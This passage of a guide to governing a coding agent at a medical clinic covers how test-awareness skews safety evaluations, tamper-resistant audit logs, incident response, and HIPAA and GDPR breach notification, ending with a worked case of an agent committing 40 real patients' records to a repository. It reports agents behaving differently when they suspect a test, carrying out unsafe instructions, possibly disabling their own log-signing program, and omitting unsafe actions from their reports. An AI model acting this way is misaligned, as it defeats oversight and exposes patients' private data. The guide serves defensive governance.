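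That comparison may exaggerate the gap, because the real conversations took place in a chat product and probably included much besides coding. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite much better evidence that it can. In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, suppressing a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test increased its covert misbehaviour.

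An agent's guess about what a test measures can bias the results in either direction. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, explains that an agent may take more risks if it thinks the test measures task completion, and refuse harmless work if it thinks the test measures safety.

*SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the rest. Suspicion may not have made it more careful, since an obvious hazard could prompt both suspicion and caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test, but carried out the unsafe instruction.

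More trials don't remove this bias. In a hypothetical example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model misbehaves in 5% of tests but 25% of real uses. Running more tests would only measure the 5% more precisely.

The clinic can narrow the gap between tests and ordinary work by building its test tasks from past repairs in its own repository, with invented patients and the same harness settings that developers use. It should also count the refused actions in real sessions, which are the best evidence it will get of what the agent does in ordinary work.

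### What the audit log must record

*Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) reproduces a table of HIPAA safeguards. The table marks both audit controls (recording and examining activity) and a procedure for responding to security incidents as "required", so the clinic can't opt out of either.

For a coding agent, each entry needs at least five things besides the time.

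| Field | Example | Use after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | coding-agent-07, with its model and version | Separates the agent's actions from the developer's |
| Person responsible | The developer who started the session | Gives investigators someone to ask |
| Task | Issue 212 | Shows whether the action had anything to do with the work |
| Data reached | Table, columns and internal record numbers | Identifies the patients involved |
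| Decision | Refused, under rule 14 | Shows which limit held and which didn't |

The log entry should leave out the data itself, or the log becomes another store of patient data. But a count of rows isn't enough. If the log shows only that the agent read 40 appointments, the clinic can't tell which patients to contact and may have to write to everyone whose record the agent could have read.

The log has to be stored where the agent can't change it. Taneja and Weber describe a program that runs on the agent's own machine and signs each log entry. Each entry also contains a digest (a short code calculated from the contents) of the previous entry, which no longer matches if that entry is edited later. They acknowledge that an agent with access to the machine could still switch the program off.

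This kind of chain also may not show that someone removed the latest entries, unless a copy of the latest digest is kept elsewhere. The clinic should send each entry immediately to a separate server, through an account that can add entries but not edit or delete them. The database, the code-hosting service and the cloud provider should send their own logs there too, because the harness can't record what a script did after it started.

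### The response, in order

When a canary alert arrives or a developer reports a problem, the person on duty should follow a written sequence.

1. Stop the agent. Pause its container instead of deleting it, and look for scheduled jobs or helper agents that it started.
2. Revoke and rotate. Disable the agent's account and replace every secret it could have read. Disabling a PostgreSQL login doesn't end connections that are already open, so someone has to close those separately.
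3. Preserve the records. Copy the transcript, the audit log, the affected files and the other systems' access logs to restricted storage, and suspend automatic deletion. With a seven-day limit on transcripts, the evidence could otherwise disappear during the investigation.
4. Establish what the agent reached and where it went. Trace each copy to the model provider, the repository, the logs and anyone who downloaded them. The agent's own account can suggest places to look, but agents often leave unsafe actions out of their reports.
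5. Restore. Recover lost or altered data from a backup, remove leaked data from the places that hold it, and repeat the acceptance tests before the agent gets its account back.
6. Notify the people and authorities that the law requires.

Responders should handle secrets before records because someone may already be using a leaked key. They should handle records before restoration because cleaning up a repository destroys evidence of who had access to what. The legal deadlines run throughout, so one person should start on the notification questions while others work on the earlier steps.

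### When HIPAA counts an incident as a breach

eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* sets out the rules in sections 164.400 to 164.414 in full. A breach is any acquisition, access, use or disclosure of PHI that the Privacy Rule doesn't permit and that compromises the security or privacy of the PHI. An agent that deletes the appointments table without exposing it may therefore not have caused a breach, although the deletion is still a security incident.

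The rule has three exclusions:

- A staff member, or someone else acting under the organisation's authority, reaches PHI unintentionally, in good faith and within the scope of that authority.
- An authorised person accidentally discloses PHI to another authorised person at the same organisation.
- The organisation believes in good faith that the unauthorised recipient couldn't reasonably have kept the information.

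The first two apply only if nobody then uses or discloses the information improperly.

Anything else that the Privacy Rule doesn't permit is presumed to be a breach unless the organisation demonstrates a low probability that someone has compromised the PHI. Its risk assessment must cover at least four factors:

1. the nature and extent of the PHI, including the types of identifiers and how easily someone could re-identify the patients
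2. the unauthorised person who used the PHI or received it
3. whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
4. how far the organisation has reduced the risk

The burden of proof is on the organisation, so poor logs count against it. HHS's *Breach Notification Rule* explains that an organisation may notify without doing the assessment. If it decides not to notify, it should keep the assessment or other evidence that supports the decision. It doesn't have to notify if the PHI was encrypted to the standard in HHS's guidance, but an agent normally reads data after decryption, so this exception will rarely apply.

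### Deadlines and the threshold of 500 people

Under HIPAA, the clinic must notify each affected patient without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 calendar days after discovering the breach. A clinic that has all the facts within a week shouldn't wait until the deadline.

Discovery means the first day the clinic knew of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence. The knowledge of any staff member counts, except the person who committed the breach. A coding agent isn't a staff member, so a note in its transcript that a file contains real names probably doesn't count as discovery, though an alert that nobody opened might well count.

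The number of people affected determines who else the clinic must tell, and when.

| People affected | Notice to HHS | Notice to the media |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 500 | Within 60 days after the end of the calendar year of discovery | None |
| 500 or more | At the same time as the patients | Within the same 60-day limit, if more than 500 live in one state or jurisdiction |

A business associate also has up to 60 days to tell the clinic about a breach, and the clinic's own 60 days to notify patients usually start when it finds out. A patient could therefore wait 120 days after a model provider discovered the breach. The clinic should ask for a notification limit of a few days in its agreement with the provider.

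The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), allows much less time. Article 33 requires the organisation to notify the supervisory authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The organisation can supply details in phases, but must explain any delay beyond 72 hours. It must document every breach, including those it doesn't report. If the risk to patients is high, Article 34 generally requires it to tell them too.

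The GDPR's definition of a breach includes loss, alteration and destruction, so the emptied appointments table would count.

The deadline is still 72 hours, but it may become longer. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that EU member states agreed a position in October 2026 that would extend it to 96 hours and require notice only when a high risk is likely. Negotiations with the European Parliament can't start until the Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

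### Is it a breach if the data went to a contracted model provider?

If the agent reads a live appointment and the harness sends it to a model provider that has a business associate agreement with the clinic, the agent has broken the second hard limit. That doesn't by itself make the disclosure "unauthorized" under HIPAA. The HHS commentary in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations* defines "unauthorized" as in a manner the Privacy Rule doesn't permit, so the clinic's own stricter rule isn't part of the test.

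If the agreement covered the session and the task needed that appointment, the disclosure was probably permitted and there was no breach. If the agent sent far more than the task needed, the disclosure may have violated the Privacy Rule's minimum necessary standard. The clinic would then have to presume a breach and carry out the assessment.

The exclusions fit this case poorly. The provider is a different organisation from the clinic, and a provider that stores prompts for 30 days can retain the information. But the four factors may well favour the clinic, because the provider has a contractual duty to protect the data and, in many cases, nobody will have read the prompt. The clinic could ask the provider to confirm in writing that no employee has viewed the data and that it will be deleted on schedule.

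Without an agreement, the disclosure isn't permitted and the low-probability argument is much harder to make. The same applies if the developer used a configuration that the agreement excludes, such as Claude Code's editor extension. Using a personal account that allows training on its sessions would be even harder to defend, and the clinic should expect to notify.

The clinic should record all these cases as broken limits, even those that aren't breaches, because the same route could send the next appointment's details to a company with no contract.

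### Forty patients in a test file

Suppose a developer at the New York clinic exports 40 live appointments to investigate a fault and leaves the file in the project folder. The agent turns the file into a test. The clinic has an agreement with the model provider, but not with the company that hosts its code, which was never meant to receive PHI.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March 2027, 16:10 | The agent commits the test file, with the patients' names and appointments, and pushes it to the private repository. A scan sends a warning to a mailbox that nobody reads. |
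| Tuesday 2 March, 19:00 | An outside contractor downloads the repository to a laptop. |
| Wednesday 3 March, 10:30 | A second developer reviews the change, recognises a patient's name and calls the person on duty. |
| 10:40 | The duty person pauses the agent and blocks access to the repository. |
| 11:00 | An administrator disables the agent's account and rotates the keys it could have read. |
| 11:30 | The administrator saves the transcript, the commit and the hosting company's access log. |
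| 15:00 | The logs show two outside companies and one contractor with copies. |
| Thursday 4 March | The team removes the file from the repository's history and replaces it with invented appointments. The contractor deletes the copy and confirms this in writing. |
| Friday 5 March | The privacy officer completes the four-factor assessment. |
| Friday 12 March | The clinic sends 40 letters. |
| Friday 30 April | The 60-day limit expires, counting from the unread warning. |
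| 29 February 2028 | Last day to report the breach to HHS. |

It is fairly clear that the clinic should notify. The file contains full names, and some of the appointments are for fertility treatment. The hosting company and the contractor had no right to the data, and the contractor acquired a copy on their laptop, whether or not anyone opened it. The deletion reduces the risk, but the clinic has only the contractor's word that no other copy exists, so it would struggle to demonstrate a low probability of compromise.

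If the hosting company had signed an agreement and nobody outside the clinic had downloaded the repository, the clinic might reasonably have reached the opposite conclusion. It would then have needed to keep the access log that supported that conclusion.

Counted from the reviewer's call on Wednesday, the deadline would be 2 May. But the clinic would probably have known about the breach on Monday if someone had read the warning, so 30 April is the safer date. State law may set an earlier deadline. Because the breach affected 40 patients, the clinic doesn't have to notify the media and can include the breach in its yearly report to HHS.

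Each letter must explain in plain language what happened and when, which types of information were involved, how the patient can reduce any harm, what the clinic is doing about it, and how to ask questions. The clinic sends it by first-class post, or by email if the patient has agreed.

If a clinic in Dublin had had the same incident and become aware of it when the reviewer called, it would have had until 10:30 on Saturday 6 March to notify the Irish authority. It could have reported the number of patients and the type of data that Wednesday afternoon, and added the contractor's confirmation later.
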